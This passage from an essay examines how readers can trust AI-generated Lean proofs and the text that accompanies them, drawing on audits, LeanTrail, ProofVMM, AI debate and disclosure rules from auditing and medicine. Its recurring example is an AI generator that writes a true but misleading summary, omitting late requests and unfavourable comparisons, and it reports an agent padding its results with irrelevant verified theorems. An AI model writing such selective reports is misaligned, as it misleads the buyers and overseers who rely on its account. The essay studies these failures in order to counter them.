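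The target has to be complete. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* warns about challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in. In one example, the challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping for "true" or "false". A solver could fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. The scheduler company could make the same mistake by asking for a number Q such that the guarantee holds for queues of up to Q requests. The generator could choose Q = 0 and prove a guarantee that covers no requests, because every request counts as waiting until it is answered. Lean's developers advise having a person or another program check every definition a solver fills in.

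Exact matching can also reject correct proofs. In a Zulip Chat Archive (2025) discussion of a similar tool, a Lean user asked how often the tool would do so over a trivial difference in syntax.

It also matters who writes the challenge file. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, examines OpenAI's October release. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper, and OpenAI supplied a comparator challenge for that corollary. Passing the challenge establishes only the corollary, so the conjecture still depends on the written proof. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

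Independent people also make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months formalizing the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the field's top journals. They wrote only the statements, reviewed each one by hand, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In seven other cases, they found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. A second collection, FormalConjectures, had received 511 corrections to its 3,604 statements by October.

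These results weaken the hope that people can safely handle the statement and leave only the proof to machines. More than a fifth of the statements were still wrong after specialists had reviewed them, and AI systems caught the errors. Formalizing statements is also slow, and for some theorems it isn't yet possible. Browning and colleagues rated 74 of the journal's recent papers as the hardest to state in Lean and formalized none of them, because mathlib lacks many of the necessary definitions.

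How much a reader has to check depends on those definitions. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. At the other extreme, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib.

The company Axiom Math recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The theorem needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. This is reasonable, because the theorem lists every finite simple group, and a definition that left one out would have made it false. But a definition that let in too many groups would have made the theorem easier to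 prove, and a proof would not expose that error.

Fixed targets therefore work best for famous problems. In Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a forum discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow distinguished claims about well-known conjectures from claims about an ordinary lemma in a preprint. Many people have reason to write and check the formal statement of a well-known conjecture. For the lemma, the average referee would have to compare the Lean code with the paper on their own. Chow considered this so much harder that he suggested setting the lemma case aside.

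### The audit of the Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge's proof is the best example of a fixed target so far. Loeffler and Stoll had already described mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement is that if s is a zero of the zeta function other than the known "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires one. The fraction 1/2 is a real number, so Lean doesn't round it down as it did the exponent in Tao's inequality.

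Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, ran an audit with Claude Code and published the results on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which covers the four questions that Buzzard had told readers to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof.

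| Question | What people checked |
| --- | --- |
| Does the formal statement mean the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted mathlib's definition. |
| Does the code compile? | Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors, and dozens of people reproduced the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only mathlib. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that. |
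| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. |

One of these checkers, con-leche, took just over three minutes on Sutherland's machine. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision, along with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. So Claude helped to find the proof, write a checker and run Sutherland's audit. That would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but other people had written two of the other kernels that accepted the proof, and Lean's official kernel had checked the formal proof about con-leche. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

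The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's release contains four more theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's page shows that the proofs match the formal statements of these theorems too, but not that the statements mean the right thing. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the statements about L-functions come from the release itself, not from mathlib. Sutherland also cautions that "GRH" (generalized Riemann hypothesis) refers here only to Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians sometimes use the name for broader claims.

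Even a careful certificate has accompanying text. In their statement, the communities congratulate Alpöge on "this achievement" and never mention Claude. They didn't check who had done the work, so a reader shouldn't take the statement as evidence about that.

### Letting someone else write the summary

Most buyers can't read Lean, so they need a summary. They could ask a second model, or a person, to write one from the formal statement alone. For the scheduler, it might read: "If at most 1,000 requests are waiting, each gets an answer within 200 milliseconds. The theorem gives no limit for longer queues." The second writer gains nothing from a sale, so framing and paltering are less likely, though still possible because models overgeneralize even when nobody gains from it. This writer also won't know about the trial logs or the eight missing theorems, so the summary will omit them.

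A related method, back-translation, checks the generator's text without discarding it. A second model translates the Lean statement into English, and someone who doesn't know Lean can then compare the result with the original claim. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) mentions a tool called claimcheck that detects errors in specifications this way.

The new translation could also be wrong. In Tao's example, a back-translator that copied the Lean code would write "n to the power 3/2", and the comparison would not reveal the error. The comparison would reveal it only if the back-translator accounted for Lean rounding this exponent down to 1.

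How much this matters depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 formal statements are wrong. If the back-translator repeats the original misreading in two of them, the comparison exposes the other eight, but if similar training leads it to repeat the misreading in eight, the comparison exposes only two. The objection is right that back-translation can't guarantee faithfulness, but a sufficiently different translator would still catch many errors. Conventional software can also help. According to Lean's manual, some external checkers can print a statement in a raw form that custom notation can't disguise.

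The same approach can replace a written proof, sometimes with a better one. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a correct proof that the trace of A² is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. The proof first changed coordinates to make the matrix diagonal, but the model's Lean version skipped that step. The trace of A² is the sum of all the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, and each product is a square because A is symmetric. An explanation based on the Lean proof would be shorter than the original. For Alpöge's proof, a full translation would presumably be as unreadable as the 250,000 pages he decided not to publish.

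### Matching a paper to its Lean code

Someone with both a paper and its Lean code can look for each of the paper's claims in the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that a small website audited its own 26 Lean files this way. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, automate most of this work with a tool called LeanTrail. One of their examples comes from a project to formalize a theorem about sets of whole numbers that contain no three evenly spaced members, such as 3, 5 and 7. Theorem 1 of the paper limits the size of such a set A, chosen from the numbers 1 to N, to at most

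N · exp(−c(log N)^β),

where β is a fixed positive number and c is a positive constant that works for every A and N.

LeanTrail extracts the theorem from the paper's source file, then searches the project's 929 Lean declarations for similar wording and names, keeping the 20 best candidates. A language model compares the paper's statement with each candidate and labels it equivalent, partial or unrelated. Separately, an ordinary program follows the proof's dependencies to check whether any of them contains `sorry`. The language model isn't given that result, so it can't mistake an unfinished proof for a finished one. Fixed rules combine the model's label with the result of the `sorry` check.

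For Theorem 1, the model found a Lean theorem named `int` and labeled it partial because `int` lets c depend on A and N, which removes nearly all the content. If N is at least 3, A can't contain every number from 1 to N, so its size is less than N. If c can be chosen after A and N, it can be made so small that the formula gives a number just below N, and the inequality holds automatically. The program also found a `sorry` in the proof. LeanTrail reported the theorem as "Partial" and recommended correcting the statement.

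Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems from three projects. Two people familiar with Lean had agreed on the correct status of each. The tool was right for 91.8% of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. Fifty of the items had no counterpart and were easy to recognize, which raised both scores.

The two models also made different kinds of errors. When Gemini labeled a result fully formalized, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only 52.4% of the results that were fully formalized. It rejected the others over differences that the human judges considered unimportant. A buyer would probably prefer GPT-6 Sol's kind of error, since a false alarm takes some of an expert's time while a false approval may go unnoticed. However, only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized, so one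 more error would change these percentages considerably. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every positive result.

LeanTrail could in principle flag mismatches like those in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes lemmas. It doesn't examine introductions, summaries or recommendations, so it would not have flagged the claim that a field had seen no progress for a decade. Its item-by-item labels could still limit the transfer of trust by showing readers exactly which claims have a proof.

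### Grading proofs and claims separately

ProofVMM, which Mickus and Petkevičius published a month later, gives each claim two grades. The technical level describes how complete the Lean proof is.

| Level | State of the work |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Prose only |
| 1 | A Lean statement that compiles, with `sorry` or an added axiom in place of a proof |
| 2 | A proof that still depends on unfinished lemmas, for example |
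| 3 | A complete proof that uses only Lean's standard axioms |
| 4 | A proof that mathlib's maintainers have reviewed for inclusion in the library |

The credited level also depends on whether the statement means what its source claims. An auditor sets a cap of 4 for a faithful statement, 2 for a special case, and 0 for a statement that is weaker or about something else. For a finished proof, the credited level is the lower of the cap and the technical level. For example, √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 holds for all nonnegative a and b, so a complete proof that covers only numbers of at least 1 has a technical level of 3 but a credited level of 0.

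The credited level depends on which claim the auditor has in mind. The scheduler theorem would get level 3 for "answers within 200 milliseconds when at most 1,000 requests are waiting" and level 0 for "always answers within 200 milliseconds". The advice to adopt the scheduler would get no level because it has no formal statement.

Mickus and Petkevičius graded ten linked projects on a public platform where people and AI systems are trying to prove that computers can multiply large integers faster than the best published method. The platform marked 254 of 289 entries, or 88%, as proved. But only three of the ten projects fully proved their intended claim. The platform marked two others as proved, though they covered only special cases.

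An AI agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, worked on one open target and produced 21 theorems that the platform accepted, but none of them brought the target closer. A developer could truthfully report 21 new verified theorems, and most readers would assume the project had advanced. ProofVMM exposes this kind of padding by tracking which theorems the target depends on.

The study's main weakness is that a single auditor judged whether the statements were faithful. The audit also relied on the platform's own checks of the proofs. Mickus and Petkevičius would place Alpöge's proof at level 3 on both scales, and at level 4 only after someone had rewritten it to mathlib's standards and the maintainers had reviewed it.

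### Letting an opponent reply

The scheduler's buyer would not reliably learn about the late requests in the trial from any of these measures. A second AI system could report them if it had the logs and was assigned to argue against the purchase. It could answer "No request was late in any verified condition" with "2% were late when the queue was longer." It could also prove the eight theorems in which the older scheduler does better, and Lean would check those proofs as strictly as the other four.

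In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued on theoretical grounds that when two well-informed parties take opposite sides, each has reason to reveal what the other hides, so even a trusting decision-maker may end up with all the relevant facts. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a similar method for AI safety called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them.

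Early debate experiments were encouraging. The judge typically had to answer questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. A year later, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

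In Khan's experiment, software marked which quotations really came from the story. A debater could still mislead the judge by accurately quoting the wrong passage, much as a generator can mislead with valid theorems. The judges' high accuracy suggests that an opponent can often correct that kind of selection.

More recent results are mixed. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved their accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points over a single adviser, but people skeptical of mainstream science gained less. Model judges that imitated human perspectives were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Also in 2025, Engels and colleagues estimated how well a weaker AI system could oversee a stronger one. When the stronger system was 400 Elo points ahead, a gap at which the better chess player would be expected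 to score about 91%, oversight through debate succeeded only 52% of the time.

Debate also seems to help mainly when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that it beat having the judge answer directly on questions about a text the judge couldn't see, but not consistently on other tasks. Debate is therefore more likely to help the scheduler's buyer if the opponent can see the logs. If the generator's developer controls access to them, the opponent may know no more than the buyer.

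An opponent can also mislead with true statements. It might prove that some pattern of traffic makes a request wait an hour, without mentioning that the company has never seen such a pattern. The generator could reply with the traffic records, so the exchange would need at least one more round. Each round takes more of the buyer's time, which may be worthwhile for a program that handles every request a company receives but not for a small lemma in a preprint.

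## Disclosure rules for text beside a verified result

An opponent can correct a misleading summary only after someone has written it, but rules can set in advance what the writer must include and where. Companies and medical researchers already work under such rules because they also publish commentary beside checked material.

### Audited figures and unaudited commentary

A company's annual report contains financial statements, which an outside auditor examines, and management's discussion of the year, which the auditor doesn't vouch for. Investors could easily assume that the audit covers both, just as a buyer could assume that Lean checked the advice to adopt the request scheduler.

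The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) addresses this problem in *ISA 720 (Revised), The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Other Information* (2015). The auditor must read the commentary, compare selected figures with the audited ones, and consider whether anything conflicts with what they learned during the audit. If something is materially wrong, the auditor asks management to correct it. If management and then the board refuse, the auditor can describe the problem in the audit report or resign.

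The auditor doesn't have to gather evidence about the commentary and gives no assurance about it. The auditor must say so in a separate section of the audit report, and must also describe there any uncorrected misstatement they found or state that there is nothing to report.

The IAASB counts commentary as misstated if it "omits or obscures" information readers need, even if every sentence in it is true. In its example, management claims to report the performance measures it uses but leaves one out. "No request was late in any verified condition" would fail this test if the reviewer had seen the trial logs, in which 2% of requests were late. Lean's kernel has no access to such logs, so a person or another AI system would have to read them.

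In the United States, the auditing standard AS 2710 gives auditors of listed companies a similar duty. They must read the commentary and consider whether its content or presentation is inconsistent with the financial statements, but they don't have to corroborate it. Unlike ISA 720, AS 2710 doesn't require the audit report to include a section warning readers that the opinion doesn't cover the commentary.

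ISA 720 doesn't apply to preliminary announcements, such as a press release about the year's profits issued before the annual report. A similar rule for Lean releases in AI mathematics would require someone to read the manuscript but not the announcement, which far more people see.

### The prominence rule

US companies calculate their official profit under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Many also publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out costs they consider unusual. Since 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies that do this to present the comparable GAAP figure with equal or greater prominence and to show how to get from one figure to the other. The prominence requirement covers earnings press releases as well as annual reports.

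Suppose a company lost $10 million under GAAP after spending $30 million to close a factory. Without the closure, it would have earned $20 million. A press release with the headline "Adjusted profit reaches $20 million" breaks the rule if the loss first appears in the fourth paragraph, even though both figures are right. The headline "Net loss of $10 million; adjusted profit of $20 million" complies. In 2016 the SEC's staff said a company can also break the rule by calling its adjusted figure "record" without describing the GAAP figure just as prominently.

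The SEC has fined companies for highlighting adjusted figures in earnings releases without giving the GAAP figures equal prominence. In December 2018, the home-security company ADT paid $100,000 to settle such charges over two of its releases.

There is some evidence that prominence affects readers. *Are Investors Influenced by Pro Forma Emphasis and Reconciliations in Earnings Announcements?* (Elliott, 2006) reports an experiment in which nonprofessional investors responded to the emphasis on adjusted earnings, not to their presence alone. Showing the adjusted and GAAP figures side by side with a reconciliation reduced the effect. But the reconciliation made professional analysts rely more on the adjusted figure, apparently because they saw that figure as more reliable.

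The rule's effect on what companies do is less clear. Heflin and Hsu (2008), in *The Impact of the SEC's Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures*, found modest declines in companies' use of adjusted earnings, including to meet analysts' forecasts. Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008), in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, found that companies became more careful about which costs they left out, but that some seemed to relabel recurring costs as one-time items so they could keep excluding them. By the 2010s, large companies were increasingly using adjusted figures. These findings are mostly about whether companies used such figures rather than where they put them, which is what the rule covers. The rule's effect is also hard to isolate because it came during the wider crackdown after the Enron scandal.

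A prominence rule would be easy to write for theorems, because the formal statement already contains the conditions. Wherever a summary gives the scheduler's 200-millisecond guarantee, it would have to give the limit of 1,000 waiting requests just as prominently. The same rule would have required OpenAI to mention the external force in the opening lines of its Navier–Stokes announcement.

### Registered outcomes and structured abstracts

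If a clinical trial tests an ineffective treatment on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who publish only that outcome will mislead readers. A proved theorem can't be a fluke in this way, but a generator that shows only four favorable theorems out of twelve is also choosing what to report after seeing the results.

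Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials unless researchers registered each trial and its main outcome before enrolling patients. *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox*, by Mellor, Corker and Whaley, gives similar reasons for registering other research: scientists may never disclose a planned study, or may switch its outcomes.

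Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after the US government had opened its public trial registry. Registration probably explains some of this drop, but standard care also improved over the same period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

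Registration doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) compared 147 adequately registered trials with the published articles and found that the main outcomes differed in 31%. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found only nine that had reported their outcomes as planned. They sent the journals letters about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of them. But nobody could have found these discrepancies without a record of the original plans.

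The abstract is the part of a paper most readers see. Under CONSORT for Abstracts, a checklist published in 2008, it should name the main outcome, give the result for each group with the size and precision of the effect, and mention harms. Hopewell and colleagues (2012) studied abstracts in five major journals. In the two that actively enforced the checklist, abstracts reported an average of 5.4 of nine items after 23 months, 53% more than expected from the earlier trend. The three that didn't enforce it showed no comparable improvement.

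Complete abstracts can still be slanted, and slant matters because it changed clinicians' ratings in the trial by Boutron and colleagues (2014). Boutron and colleagues (2010) had earlier found slanted conclusions in 58% of abstracts of trials published in 2006 that showed no significant benefit on the main outcome. Jellison and colleagues later found slant in 56% of abstracts of similar trials in psychiatry and psychology, published between 2012 and 2017. The two samples cover different fields, so they can't show that the checklist had no effect on slant, but they do suggest that it didn't solve the problem. An abstract can follow the checklist by reporting the disappointing main result and still devote its conclusion to a secondary outcome that went well.

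### Rules proposed for AI mathematics

In June 2026, two months before *Ten Advances*, a working group convened by Jim Portegies published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Two of its concerns are about the text that accompanies results: models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the work they draw on, and companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, to suit "market timelines". Such announcements tend to exaggerate the role of AI tools, underrate earlier human work, and treat success on particular problems as a measure of a product's general reasoning.

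Alper and colleagues recommend that every paper include a section on the tools and computing resources used. They hold human authors responsible for correctness and for complete, accurate citations. Authors should search for the sources of a result, and if they can't establish them, they should say so in the paper. Press releases may support a peer-reviewed publication but can't replace it.

In the *Ten Advances* announcement, OpenAI expressed respect for the signers and took responsibility for the correctness of its proofs, but didn't mention the citations. It also rejected the recommendation by Alper and colleagues that only humans receive credit, refusing to claim human authorship for proofs its model had generated. How a proof came about matters more to a reader than whose name is on it, and both sides could explain that by stating what the model did and what people did.

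Kallel and El Louadi propose more specific disclosures for machine-generated discoveries.

| What the developer should report | What a reader could learn from it | What OpenAI reported for *Ten Advances* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems attempted and abandoned | The success rate | No number |
| How it selected the problems | Whether the list favored problems that suit the model | "A selection of ten", with no procedure |
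| Total computing cost, including failures | The likely cost of solving another problem | About $2,000, for the successes only |
| Human hours spent on formalizing and on reviewing the statements | How much the work depended on people | No hours, only that staff helped with the manuscripts and Lean proofs |
| Who reviewed the statements, and their qualifications | How far to trust that the code means what the words say | "Agent-reviewed" |
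| Which definitions are local | How much an auditor has to read | No list, but the code contains 218 |

Anyone can check the last item, because a program can extract local definitions from the code, but readers would have to take the developer's word for the first four. Kallel and El Louadi don't ask for prompts, which readers would need to judge claims of autonomy, or for a history of earlier work, so the schema would not have prevented the disputes over credit.

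Kallel and El Louadi also suggest four levels of assurance. The first requires only that Lean's kernel has accepted the proof. The second requires the developer to put the statements in separate files for auditors, as OpenAI did in August. The third requires a named expert to audit the statement, and the fourth also requires a published argument that it matches the informal claim. They place OpenAI's May result on unit distances at the fourth level because mathematicians had published a human-verified version of the argument. That result came without a Lean proof, so a high level on this scale doesn't always include the checks below it.

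### The review-status field

OpenAI did disclose one awkward fact about *Ten Advances*, which is that its review status is "agent-reviewed". The status appears in the repository's `formalization.yaml`, a file that describes the project in a standard format. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the file also gives the model, a running time of one week, and twelve main results, each with its Lean declaration, location and axioms.

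The label doesn't identify the agent or what the agent compared. Sienicki and Sienicki sort their own collection of reviews into more informative categories: a report by a human, a report by a human with AI help, and an AI-led analysis that a human checked and adopted. If they don't know how someone produced a report, they leave it unclassified.

The label is also hard to find. OpenAI left it out of the announcement and wrote instead that each argument has a "Lean certificate". Under a prominence rule, OpenAI would also have to disclose in that sentence that an AI agent had reviewed the formal statements.

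Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs that opened in August, now requires the same kind of file for entry. Tao (2026), who sits on its scientific advisory board, writes in *Palomar* that the registry runs comparator and also has a language model judge whether the informal description appears to match the formal statement. He stresses that these checks fall well short of peer review.

Palomar also requires authors either to declare that the formalization presents a new result or to name a source that it formalizes, adapts or proves independently. The submission template has an invalid placeholder for the review status, so an author can't leave a reassuring value in place by accident.

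Two other collections label unreviewed work clearly. A notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that Lean has checked the proofs but that people still need to verify whether the statements match the papers. AxiomMath's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a translation of a 7,500-page work on algebraic geometry, keeps code that a person has checked in one part of the library and unreviewed AI-written code in another. These labels serve the same purpose as the auditor's disclaimer, but neither collection requires anyone to read the accompanying text for inconsistencies, which is an auditor's other duty.

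### The scheduler summary, rewritten

Before any rules apply, the generator's summary of the scheduler might read:

> This scheduler is formally verified. Fast responses are guaranteed in 95% of hours, and no request was late in any verified condition. It beats your present scheduler in four verified comparisons. We recommend adopting it immediately.

Every factual claim in it is true. Suppose the generator attempted 14 theorems and proved 13 of them: the 200-millisecond guarantee and all twelve comparisons. A version that follows the rules might read:

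> Each request gets an answer within 200 milliseconds if at most 1,000 requests are waiting. Your queue passes that limit in about 5% of hours, or eight hours a week, and the proof gives no guarantee then. In our trial, 2% of requests took longer than 200 milliseconds, all of them while the queue was over the limit. We compared the worst-case response times of this scheduler and your current one under twelve traffic patterns, which we listed before starting. Yours was faster in eight and this one in four. We don't know how common each pattern is in your traffic. Lean checked the guarantee and the twelve comparisons. We also tried to prove the guarantee for queues of up to 3,000 requests and failed. An AI system has reviewed the formal statements, but no person has. Lean did not check the traffic figures, the trial results or the following advice. We suggest testing both schedulers in your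 busiest hours before you decide.

The prominence rule puts the queue limit in the first sentence. The text mentions the late requests because of the auditors' rule on omissions, and the eight losses because of registration. It mentions the failed attempt and the reviewer because Kallel and El Louadi's schema calls for them. None of the rules dictates the recommendation, so the generator could still advise the company to adopt the scheduler at once, but that advice would look odd below these facts.

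The new version is about six times as long. A buyer who stops after the first paragraph still learns about the guarantee, its limit and the late requests, but not about the comparisons. If the company's main question is which scheduler is faster, the second paragraph should come first.

### Whether the rules would work

Critics object that disclosure rules invite box-ticking, and *Ten Advances* provides an example. According to noze, the repository credits two earlier Lean projects on sphere packing and records that OpenAI contacted their authors. Crediting the code did not address Stephen Miller's complaint to Scientific American, which was about an uncredited idea in the manuscript. Rules work better when someone can check the disclosure and reject it, as the two journals that enforced CONSORT for Abstracts did. "List the problems you attempted" is a better requirement than "describe your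 work fairly" because it is easier to check.

Enforcement will be harder in AI mathematics. Medical journals can refuse to publish a trial, and the SEC can fine a company. Alper and colleagues concede that mathematicians have no comparable say in AI companies' decisions. Palomar can reject a submission, but the company can still announce its results on its own website.

Another objection is that people don't read disclosures. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement. Disclosure can also make advice worse. In an experiment from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers earned more when other participants overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who knew this incentive would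 be disclosed suggested about $24 on average, compared with $20 when it stayed hidden. Participants who learned of the incentive did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase.

These findings support putting the decisive fact in the first sentence instead of in a notice. They are weaker reasons against disclosing at all, because a few careful readers can inform many others. Kallel and El Louadi found "agent-reviewed" in a file that hardly anyone opens, and people who never saw the repository can now learn about it from their paper. This works best when the result is famous. Nobody is likely to write about one company's scheduler, so its buyer has to read the summary or pay someone else to.

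The hardest omissions to prevent are those that nobody outside the company knows about. A prominence rule can make a generator put eight losses next to four wins only if someone can tell that the losses exist. Registration helps in medicine partly because trials are hard to run in secret, because they take years and need patients, hospitals and ethics committees. A proof search may take three hours and leave no trace outside the company. A developer could search first, register only the problems it had solved, and then report a perfect score. To prevent this, an outsider has to choose the problems and release them to everyone at the same time, as First Proof did.
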